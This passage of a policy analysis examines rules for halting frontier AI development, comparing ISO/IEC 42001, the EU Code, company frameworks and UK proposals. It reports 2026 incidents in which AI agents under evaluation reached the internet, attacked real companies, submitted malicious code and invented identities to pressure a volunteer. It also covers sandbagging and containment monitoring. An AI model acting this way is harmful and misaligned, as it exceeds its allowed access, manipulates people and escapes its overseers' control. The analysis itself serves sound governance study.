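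A halted model still exists as a file that could be stolen, so the rule has to cover security. The rule needs a restart condition because without one, management can end a halt whenever it loses patience. The halt could also continue indefinitely, and managers who fear that will be slow to call one.

Switching off a running system is a much smaller step than halting a development programme. An operator can switch off an AI agent by ending a process on certain computers, which may take minutes. Halting a programme means keeping staff from restarting the run elsewhere, training a similar model or experimenting with the existing weights, possibly for months. A company can also do either without the other. It might shut down a misbehaving agent but keep training its successor, or suspend the successor but keep selling the current model. A rule that a person must always be able to switch the system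 off therefore doesn't cover a dangerous training programme.

### The nearest provisions of ISO/IEC 42001

The deployment control, A.6.2.5, comes closest to a halt control. If the strict developer's release requirements include a gain of no more than 5 steps, that limit serves as a trigger, and the tests the developer defines under the verification and validation control serve as a measurement. But training can continue after a failed test, and so can internal use unless the developer counts it as deployment.

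After release, the control on operation and monitoring requires the developer to look for problems and plan repairs and updates. Taking the service offline could count as a repair, but the control doesn't specify any finding that would require it. If its plan allowed a month for updates, a developer could log a series of cyberattacks by its users, issue an update a month later, and still have followed the plan.

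Clause 10, on corrective action, requires a developer that finds a nonconformity to bring it under control and deal with the consequences. If staff released a model before the required tests, withdrawing it would be the obvious way to do this. However, the clause sets no deadline, and it doesn't apply to a dangerous model whose release broke no rule.

A designated manager can let work continue by accepting the residual risk under clause 6.1.3, but nobody has a duty to stop work. A manager who refuses to sign presumably holds up the treatment plan, but the clause doesn't specify whether the next step is more safeguards, a delay or cancellation.

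None of these provisions covers securing a halted model or restarting work on it. The strict developer could fill these gaps by including its whole rule in its management system. An auditor could then ask for the date of the trial, the time the run stopped, the access records for the weights and the result of the repeat trial. So a certified developer doesn't have to be able to halt development or deployment unless its own rules or a law require it.

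### The EU Code's rule on proceeding

The EU's Code reverses the default by requiring a favourable finding before a developer can go ahead. METR's template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), shows how this could work. The developer proceeds with development, release or use only when it has deemed the corresponding risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. Because the rule covers development and internal use, keeping a dangerous model in-house isn't enough to comply. Work can restart once a new assessment finds the risk acceptable.

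A rule of this kind depends on how often the developer evaluates the model. In the template, the developer runs light evaluations each time the model's effective computing power doubles, after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools or new teams access to it. The developer carries out a full assessment before release, after any material change, and at least every six months for the most capable models on the market, with a few exceptions. METR offers much of this schedule as an example, and a signatory could choose other evaluation points if it justified them.

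The template also shows why some halts have to come before training. One of its risk tiers covers models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks at or below the cost of hiring human experts. Before developing such a model, the company must have security at RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Tests can't confirm that a model is in this tier until it has been built, so the company has to forecast when its models will reach the tier and delay training if its security isn't ready.

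The Code's rule is much closer to a halt control than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but it sets no deadline for stopping work. Since developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, one with lenient criteria might never have to stop unless the AI Office successfully disputed them.

### The stopping clauses in company frameworks

In December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had conditions for halting deployment. Only six of those, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, also had conditions for halting development. The other three, from Amazon, Naver and xAI, therefore had no stated point at which to stop training. Magic's and NVIDIA's frameworks had conditions for halting development but not deployment, and Cohere's had neither.

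The wording of these clauses affects how much they require. Meta's framework committed it to stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold "and cannot be mitigated". A company that always has another safeguard to try may never have to stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem because it requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, so the company must stop any work that lacks them, even if it expects to have them soon. However, OpenAI still decides which safeguards are sufficient.

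### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained one of the best-known commitments to halt development. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable at each capability level, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it fell behind on those measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures cannot keep up.

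Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives a fuller reason: the overall risk depends on all frontier developers, but each controls only its own models, which creates a collective action problem. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

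A narrower stopping clause still applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or seems about to, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The delay can therefore end because a rival catches up, even if nobody has shown that the model is safe.

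Outside the specified scenarios, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". An auditor could check whether Anthropic had considered pausing, for example by reading meeting minutes, but could not check how strongly it had considered doing so.

The new policy is more precise about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve it. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. These provisions leave a record of decisions to continue, which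 would help anyone challenging one.

| Part of a halt control | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU Code, as METR's template applies it | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A failed release requirement, if the developer has written one | A risk that the developer doesn't deem acceptable | A highly capable model, a clear lead and no strong safety argument |
| Measurement | Tests that the developer chooses | Evaluations at points that the developer chooses | Anthropic's own finding on automated research |
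| Who decides | A manager whom the developer designates | Left to the developer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust |
| Deadline | None | None | None |
| What stops | Deployment | Development, release or use | Development and deployment |
| Security during the halt | Left to the developer | Protection of weights to suit the risk tier | Nothing specific to a halt |
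| Restart condition | The model meets the release requirements | A new assessment finds the risk acceptable | A strong safety argument, or the loss of the lead |

Critics objected more to the reversal than to the reasoning behind it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them conclude no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything.

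*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic author giving personal views, answers that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. The post also accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if others did not, and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had more than a dozen times described the policy as binding, and that some had told the commenter to hold the company accountable for it.

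Both sides can be right, since a policy may allow revision while staff describe it as fixed. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have to go by the written policy, so certification would have protected the old pause commitment only until Anthropic properly replaced it.

### OpenAI's halt of August 2026

OpenAI's first large test of its own stopping clause came on 6 August 2026. After several days of internal evaluations, the company concluded it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that threshold. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

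The next day, OpenAI announced that it was pausing all internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI did not wait to confirm the capability and acted because it could not rule it out. This cautious reading of a trigger has a similar effect to a safety margin.

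Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider halt. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the halt to the evidence about Astra and to an earlier incident in which other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Because the two causes overlap, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the halt was due to the written trigger.

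After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first switched off systems that were already running, pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. Its pause in reinforcement learning halted the development programme itself.

OpenAI had defined the "Critical" threshold in advance, along with the principle that work at that level needs safeguards. But it wrote many of the security requirements during the halt, including stronger isolation for code that models write and network controls designed so that one breach would not give access to the internet. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, presumably because stopping this research would have delayed the evidence needed to end the halt. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*,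 the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI both wrote the restart conditions and judged whether it had met them, so it could have made them as strict or as lenient as it chose.

The most complete halt rule that came out of the episode covers single activities, not a whole programme. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to" pause the activity, which is weaker than "must". The rule sets a trigger, a measurement, people who decide and a deadline, and it favours stopping when the evidence is unclear. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

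### The British institute's pause

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities but is not a developer. Its halt of one evaluation shows that an organisation can be good at stopping but poor at noticing when it should. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

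The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, they took 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer into approving its code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

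This behaviour began on 25 July, so AISI took about three days to notice it and one hour to stop it. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation, and its general security monitoring raised an alert only because the agent happened to use Tor. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A rule requiring a new decision for each generation of models might have caught this.

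AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a reassessment of how it designs the evaluations and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute had made these changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluation activity after a pause of about two months.

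AISI could therefore already stop before the incident, but it wrote the restart conditions afterwards. The public could check AISI against those conditions, although "tighter" has no defined threshold. Other organisations had similar gaps. After the incident, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the terms of outside tests of its models, including their "stop conditions".

### Anthropic's pauses

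Anthropic noticed its own problem much later than AISI did. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, which it attributed to an outside company's misconfigured test environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* reports that the earliest happened in April. Anthropic found none of them until it began a review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar case. Two of the affected organisations learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them.

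In response, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly halted its internal ones, according to WDEZ, an American radio station. The trigger was another company's announcement, which nobody could have written into a rule. A rule requiring work to stop when a model attacks a real company would not have stopped any work from April to July, because Anthropic didn't know this had happened.

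Anthropic's changes address that weakness. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes a system that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or gets internet access, blocks the activity and alerts the people in charge. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber tests to better-isolated environments and had unreleased models try to break out so it could find and repair weak points.

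In October, Anthropic took a narrower measure and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did so after reporting in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Evaluations that didn't need the internet could continue, so the suspension was less disruptive than a full halt. It also kept models under test from reaching real websites, so Anthropic didn't have to predict what they would do there.

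### Will a company stop alone?

Anthropic argues against promising to stop unilaterally. In its account, if a careful developer pauses because its safeguards aren't ready and its rivals continue, the company with the weakest protections sets the pace of development. The careful developer also loses influence over the industry and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The world may end up less safe than if the developer had carried on.

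Whether this is true depends on two quantities. Let r be the risk that the halt removes, and d the amount by which rivals' risk rises because of the halt. The halt increases the total risk only if d is greater than r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful developer's model adds 4 in 1,000 to the annual chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 10. If the halt pushes the rivals' figure up to 12, the total falls from 14 to 12 and stopping was right. If their figure rises to 16, so does the total, and stopping made matters worse. (Adding the risks together is accurate enough when they are this small.)

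A halt control is meant for cases where r is large, which is when the argument for continuing is weakest. A rival gains little from a two-week halt and possibly a great deal from a year-long one, so d should grow with the length of the halt. Anthropic's reasoning is more convincing against an open-ended promise to stop until a model is safe than against a short halt with a restart condition that the company can meet.

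The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks while its competitors continued, despite what OpenAI called great cost and delays to its research. But the halts lasted weeks, or about two months at AISI, which has no commercial rivals, so they are not evidence that a company would stop alone for a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubts that OpenAI's restraint would survive commercial pressure, citing Anthropic's reversal in February. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others move ahead without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen.

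Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also use this argument to justify continuing, and most developers probably do think so. If they all reason this way, none of them will stop, even though each might have preferred that they all stop. thezvi describes a related worry that other companies have little reason to make a commitment that Anthropic has given up.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by making its promise conditional. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting its industry-wide recommendations, but it warns that it will often lack the information to know whether they are. An outside auditor who checked several developers against the same halt rule could supply some of that information. Anthropic similarly thinks that third parties should ideally govern all frontier developers, and that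 in the shorter run standards bodies and auditors might review safety arguments and enforce high standards on a voluntary basis.

Voluntary certification would help most among companies that already want to stop together. The developer with the weakest protections, which is the one the others fear, could choose not to apply. Only a government can require a developer to stop without its consent.

### The Commons committee on a power to stop

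On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the United Kingdom lacks powers to restrict or halt AI deployment. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, discusses this under the heading "Power to stop" as one of ten critical gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

AISI can test a model, but it isn't a regulator, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. The committee points out that this doesn't guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The developer could still release a model that AISI judged too dangerous. The committee wants government, accountable to Parliament, to make the final decision on which risks society should accept.

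Several of the other gaps correspond to parts of a halt control. The UK has no definitions of acceptable harms or risk thresholds, so an official with the power to stop a model would have no agreed criteria for when to do so. It also has no independent verification of developers' safety claims, so the official would have to rely on the developer's measurements. The committee lists weak controls on training, internal use and containment as a separate gap from the power to halt deployment. A law that only created a power to halt deployment would leave a developer free to train a dangerous model and use it internally. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as the publication of a model's weights.

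The report has had some political effect. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he wanted to begin "a new conversation about AI". He read out a letter from AISI warning that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) writes that the Prime Minister picked up many of the report's principles.

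Even a strong British power to halt development or deployment would have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could perhaps keep such a model off its own market, but it could not order a laboratory in California to stop a training run. Members of the US Congress have proposed laws that would let their own government block dangerous models. The committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security.

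## Can existing standards be combined to close the gap?

A developer can adopt a safety margin and a halt rule without a new standard by writing both into the management system that ISO/IEC 42001 already requires. Its certifier then has to check that the developer follows them. If enough developers did this, the existing standards might be enough.

### Writing the rules into ISO/IEC 42001

The strict developer could enter its limit of 5 steps, with its margin of 2 steps, as a risk criterion, adopt the seven-part halt rule as an operating procedure, and list both as its own controls in the statement of applicability. If a trial then measures a gain of 4 steps on a Monday and the training run is still going on Thursday, the auditor can see this in the logs and report a nonconformity. The developer then has to find and correct the cause or risk losing its certificate.

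The company could have all this in place within months, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years from project plan to publication. Its managers can also agree on a number that national standards bodies would never approve, and revise it when a new generation of models makes the old trial too easy. The auditor can see test results that the company would never publish. A developer needs some system for tracking its commitments anyway if it has to follow its own framework under California's SB 53 or justify its safety margin under the EU Code.

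However, audits come late, because ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers, requires them only about once a year. Auditors also work from samples. An auditor who arrives in March may discover that the company ignored its halt rule the previous June, but by then the model has been on sale for months. Staff may still be more careful because they expect an audit.

A bigger weakness is that the auditor still has almost no basis for asking why the limit is 5 steps rather than the lenient developer's 100.

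Even identical limits may mean different things. Suppose two companies both accept a gain of 5 steps, but one tests its model on people with no scientific training and gives them two weeks, while the other gives biology graduates an afternoon. The same model could pass one trial and fail the other, and customers comparing the two certificates would see no difference.

The company can also loosen its limit later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic announced those changes, but a company under no legal obligation could make them privately.

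A developer can reduce these problems by publishing its limit and its test, and by promising 90 days' notice before it loosens either. If the promise is part of its management system, the auditor can also check whether the developer keeps it. The developer could still remove the notice period, though it would presumably have to give 90 days' notice first.

The problems mostly disappear if someone else supplies the numbers. For example, a government buying AI services could accept bids only from certified companies whose criteria include a limit of 5 steps, measured by a named test, for the length of the contract. But those conditions would in effect be a complementary standard. The case for using ISO/IEC 42001 as it is therefore depends on whether another standard already contains such conditions.

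### The general risk standards and the Oxford Martin comparison

ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for help with risk criteria, so the general risk standards are the obvious candidates for closing the gap. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025) is the most direct comparison of these standards with company frameworks. Its 23 authors came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, SaferAI, the AI Standards Hub and other organisations.

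The comparison covers the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, which were chosen because they were among the most established. It compares them with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, and draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51 and the medical-device standard ISO 14971 where these add something. It looks at six parts of risk management: the overall system, risk criteria, identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment. It excludes ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of what a management-system standard governs. The findings on risk criteria probably apply to ISO/IEC 42001 too, since it relies on ISO/IEC 23894 for those criteria, but the comparison doesn't assess the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 or what certification adds.

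Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks and the standards have nearly opposite strengths. The frameworks start with a list of dangers and attach thresholds and safeguards to them. The standards describe how to search for risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but don't list specific dangers. An organisation following them should also explain how it measures likelihood and consequences, how uncertain its information is, and how it treats several risks in combination.

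Most frameworks leave these things out. Ziosi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the same tier represents the same level of risk across categories within one framework, so a company's fourth tier for weapons might be far more dangerous than its fourth tier for automated research. A model can also pass five separate limits by staying just under each one, although its total risk may be nearly five times what any one limit allows.

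The standards lack several practices that frontier developers already follow. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents, and risk standards rarely include stress tests by outsiders. Anthropic and Microsoft adopted the practice of running a quick test first and a thorough one if the quick test finds warning signs, but risk standards rarely include this either.

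Neither general standard contains a safety margin. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can treat a risk by not starting, or not continuing, the activity that causes it. But this is one option in a list that also includes taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, and the standard is only guidance.

The memo ends with recommendations for future standards and doesn't advise companies on how to combine the current ones. It recommends deciding in advance what each result can trigger, such as adding safeguards, withholding release or stopping development, and tying every threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm. Its evidence is limited because it compares documents rather than company practices, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. Still, a group that included several people who work on standards read both sets of documents closely and concluded that the field needed something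 new.

### Borrowing from dangerous products

ISO/IEC Guide 51 is written for committees that draft safety standards, and a developer can't be certified against it. But it contains two ideas that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. First, it bases tolerable risk on the current values of society, whereas the note in ISO/IEC 42001 refers to the risk an organisation is willing to retain. Second, it has assessors evaluate a risk both before and after they apply safeguards. This separates the decision to release from the choice of safeguards. Otherwise, a company might treat the release decision as settled once it has installed a filter.

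ISO 14971 sets requirements that provide a fairly good rule for when not to release a product. A manufacturer of insulin pumps, for example, must write down its criteria for acceptable risk, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce the risks and evaluate what remains. If a remaining risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. If the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must change the pump or its intended use, or abandon the pump.

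However, ISO 14971 doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk either. It works in medicine partly because a manufacturer with lenient criteria still has to persuade regulators, who can keep its device off the market. A frontier developer that adopted the standard voluntarily would complete the same paperwork without having to persuade a regulator. Weighing benefits against risks would also be different. A diabetic who uses an insulin pump gets both the benefit and most of the risk, while the benefits of an AI model go largely to its users and the risk that it contributes to a pandemic falls on everyone.

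One clause of ISO 14971 would be directly useful because frontier developers often argue that a new model is close enough to the last one to need less testing. Under this clause, a manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the devices could affect the hazards. Meta and Anthropic both used comparisons between models to decide how much to test, but Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether either company evaluated the differences as the clause requires.

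Functional safety standards would add numerical limits on failure rates. At the strictest level of IEC 61508, a safety function that runs continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The AI committee is working on a related Technical Specification on functional safety and AI systems, which it registered in May 2024. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* lists the part on requirements.

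Functional safety is best suited to systems like a factory camera that uses AI to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. The camera fails if it misses the person. A frontier model that explains how to make a virus when asked hasn't failed in this sense, because it has done what the user wanted. Engineers could treat the filter that blocks such answers as the safety function and set a target for its failure rate, but a rate measured in random tests would be a poor guide to how often the filter fails under deliberate attack. Functional safety also relies on a "safe state", which for a robot arm usually means standing still, but switching off a model doesn't stop someone from stealing it.

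### A shared test without a shared limit

ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposed international standard for testing generative AI, is a more promising candidate for solving the comparability problem. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed the standard so that different organisations can get results that others can reproduce and compare. It would standardise approaches to benchmarking and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The AI committee considered the proposal at its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, which more than 35 national bodies attended.

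If a standard of this kind fixed who the novices are, how much time they get and what help they may use, the strict and the lenient developer would have to report the same gain of 15 steps. Customers could then see that only one of them found this gain unacceptable. That would be progress, and it might shame the lenient developer into changing its limit.

It would not oblige the lenient developer to do so, though, and it is unclear how far the tests will cover frontier dangers. The proposal builds on Singapore's AI Verify toolkit and its starter kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications, but a customer-service chatbot needs different tests from a model that might help someone build a weapon. A public standard could hardly publish instructions for making a virus, so it would have to describe the format of the tests and leave the questions to a body that can keep them secret.

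### NIST and the Berkeley profile

The clearest sentence about halting in any of these documents comes from the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework by NIST, the US standards agency. Under the framework, if a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently (quoted in Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*).

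NIST's AI Risk Management Framework says that when a system poses unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop until the risk can be sufficiently managed. The controls of ISO/IEC 42001 do not provide for stopping both. NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024, which adapts the framework to systems such as chatbots, goes a little further. It lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk, and suggests that organisations prepare a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk.

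NIST's framework is voluntary, and its sentence on catastrophic risks uses "should". Even if a developer copied that sentence into its management system and changed "should" to "shall", its auditor would have to decide when catastrophic risks are "present". Read literally, this could cover every frontier model, since none has a catastrophic risk of exactly zero. A lenient developer would instead apply it only to models it says have such risks, and could point out that NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation.

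The framework also calls for mechanisms to deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people to be responsible for those mechanisms. This is closer to switching off a misbehaving agent than to halting a programme.

Barrett and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote their profile to fit NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to general-purpose models. Of all the documents, it comes closest to covering frontier safety. Its factors for catastrophic harm include misuse for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, harmful deception of humans, and loss of control over an AI system. Barrett and colleagues also warn of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

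Barrett and colleagues require anyone who uses the profile, at a minimum, to set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. Users must also update the main risk assessments before each go/no-go decision, especially decisions on major stages of development or deployment and the investments behind them. A developer that followed these steps would have to decide whether to go ahead with a large training run before paying for it. However, a go/no-go decision is weaker than a halt control because the profile doesn't specify which results require a "no-go".

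The profile also recommends tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, covered a risk only if it was measurable, among other conditions. OpenAI's rule makes thresholds firmer, but it could leave out loss of control while the tests for it are poor, when a developer has most reason to worry about it.

University researchers wrote the profile, and its weakness is that no standards body has approved it and nobody certifies companies against it. A developer can adopt only the parts it likes. If it adopts all of them and writes them into its ISO/IEC 42001 system as requirements, an auditor can check them, but the developer still chooses the thresholds.

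### Europe's quality-management standard

In May 2024 the EU's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final AI Act, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for quality management under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the Act. The European Commission's decision to list it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies that follow EN 18286 now get a legal presumption that they meet the corresponding duties under the Act, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give them.

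The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) that went out for comment is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in several ways. Test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results, and cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The provider must finish validation before the system goes on the market or into service, and a company's own use of a system it built counts as putting it into service. Reports of serious incidents are due within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. If a system breaks the rules, corrections can include withdrawing, disabling or recalling it.

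The draft also deletes "generally implied" from the definition of a requirement. Those words might have supported an argument against the lenient developer that common practice can imply a requirement. Without them, and with quality defined as compliance with regulation, an auditor would have to find the limit in the law.

The standard is not designed to support the AI Act's duties for frontier models. The abstract of the published version, on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes it as intended primarily for high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by their sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants. The draft's annex matches its clauses to the Act's articles on such systems. It does not list Article 55, which contains the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer could follow the standard voluntarily for a frontier model, but would not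 be presumed to meet those duties as a result.

The draft also contains no safety margin. Providers use their own risk management systems to decide whether risks are acceptable. The draft's rules on monitoring after release have providers define, where applicable, tolerances "within which exceeding a threshold is considered acceptable". This is reasonable for a translation tool whose error rate varies from week to week, but for a dangerous capability it would allow the limit to be exceeded, whereas a safety margin would require action before the limit is reached.

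### What the combination achieves

If the lenient developer adopted all of these documents, the Berkeley profile would lead it to assess biological weapons and loss of control, and a finished test standard would give it the same measurements as its competitors. It would have to estimate severity and probability, as a pump manufacturer does, and record a go/no-go decision before each large training run. Its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check that it had done all this.

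The company would then compare the gain of 15 steps with its limit of 100 and decide to go ahead. Outsiders might find out more about the decision, and some of the company's staff might be ashamed of it. The table shows why the company would still have followed all the documents on at least one defensible reading.

| Document | Quantitative safety margin | Halt control | Frontier-specific risks |
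|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 with the developer's own rules | Auditable if the developer writes one | Auditable if the developer writes one | Whichever the developer adds |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | None | Stopping is an option for treating risk | None listed |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | None | None | None |
| ISO 14971 | None; the manufacturer sets the criteria | A device needs acceptable risk, or benefits that outweigh it | None |
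| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (in development) | Its field sets targets for failure rates | Its field relies on a safe state | Not its subject |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 (proposed) | None; it concerns test methods | None | Depends on the tests it includes |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | None; the organisation sets its tolerance | Recommends ceasing work if risk is unacceptable | Weapons and cyberattacks, in the profile |
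| Berkeley profile | Thresholds that the developer sets | Go/no-go decisions at major stages | Weapons, cyberattacks, deception and loss of control |
| prEN 18286, the draft of EN 18286 | Limits for test results, which the provider sets | Withdrawal, disabling or recall of a system that breaks the rules | None; meant for high-risk systems |

None of the documents requires a frontier developer to keep a numerical margin from a limit or specifies a result at which training must stop, so combining them can't create either requirement. Combining them can produce a much better assessment, however, and a developer that wants to be strict could build most of a good safety programme from them.

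The standards are hard to combine because they define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 31000 define it as an effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, while ISO 14971 and the European draft define it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A developer that used both definitions could record a possible commercial success as a risk under the first but not the second. More seriously, it could use the first definition to offset a danger to the public with a benefit to itself. Any company that combined the standards would have to choose one definition, and an auditor would need to know which.

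### What a certificate shows about safety

A management standard that sets no limits might still make companies safer. Researchers have found some evidence of this effect in older standards.

*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American industrial facilities. Those certified under ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their pollution more than those without certification, after allowing for differences in their earlier records. Although ISO 14001 doesn't cap emissions, managing pollution systematically apparently helped, which supports the case for using ISO/IEC 42001 as it is. But the Clean Air Act also applied to these facilities, so their management systems had outside limits to work with.

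ISO 9001 is a quality standard, and its effect on safety was smaller. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) found that, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, adopters of the standard grew faster and were more likely to survive. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

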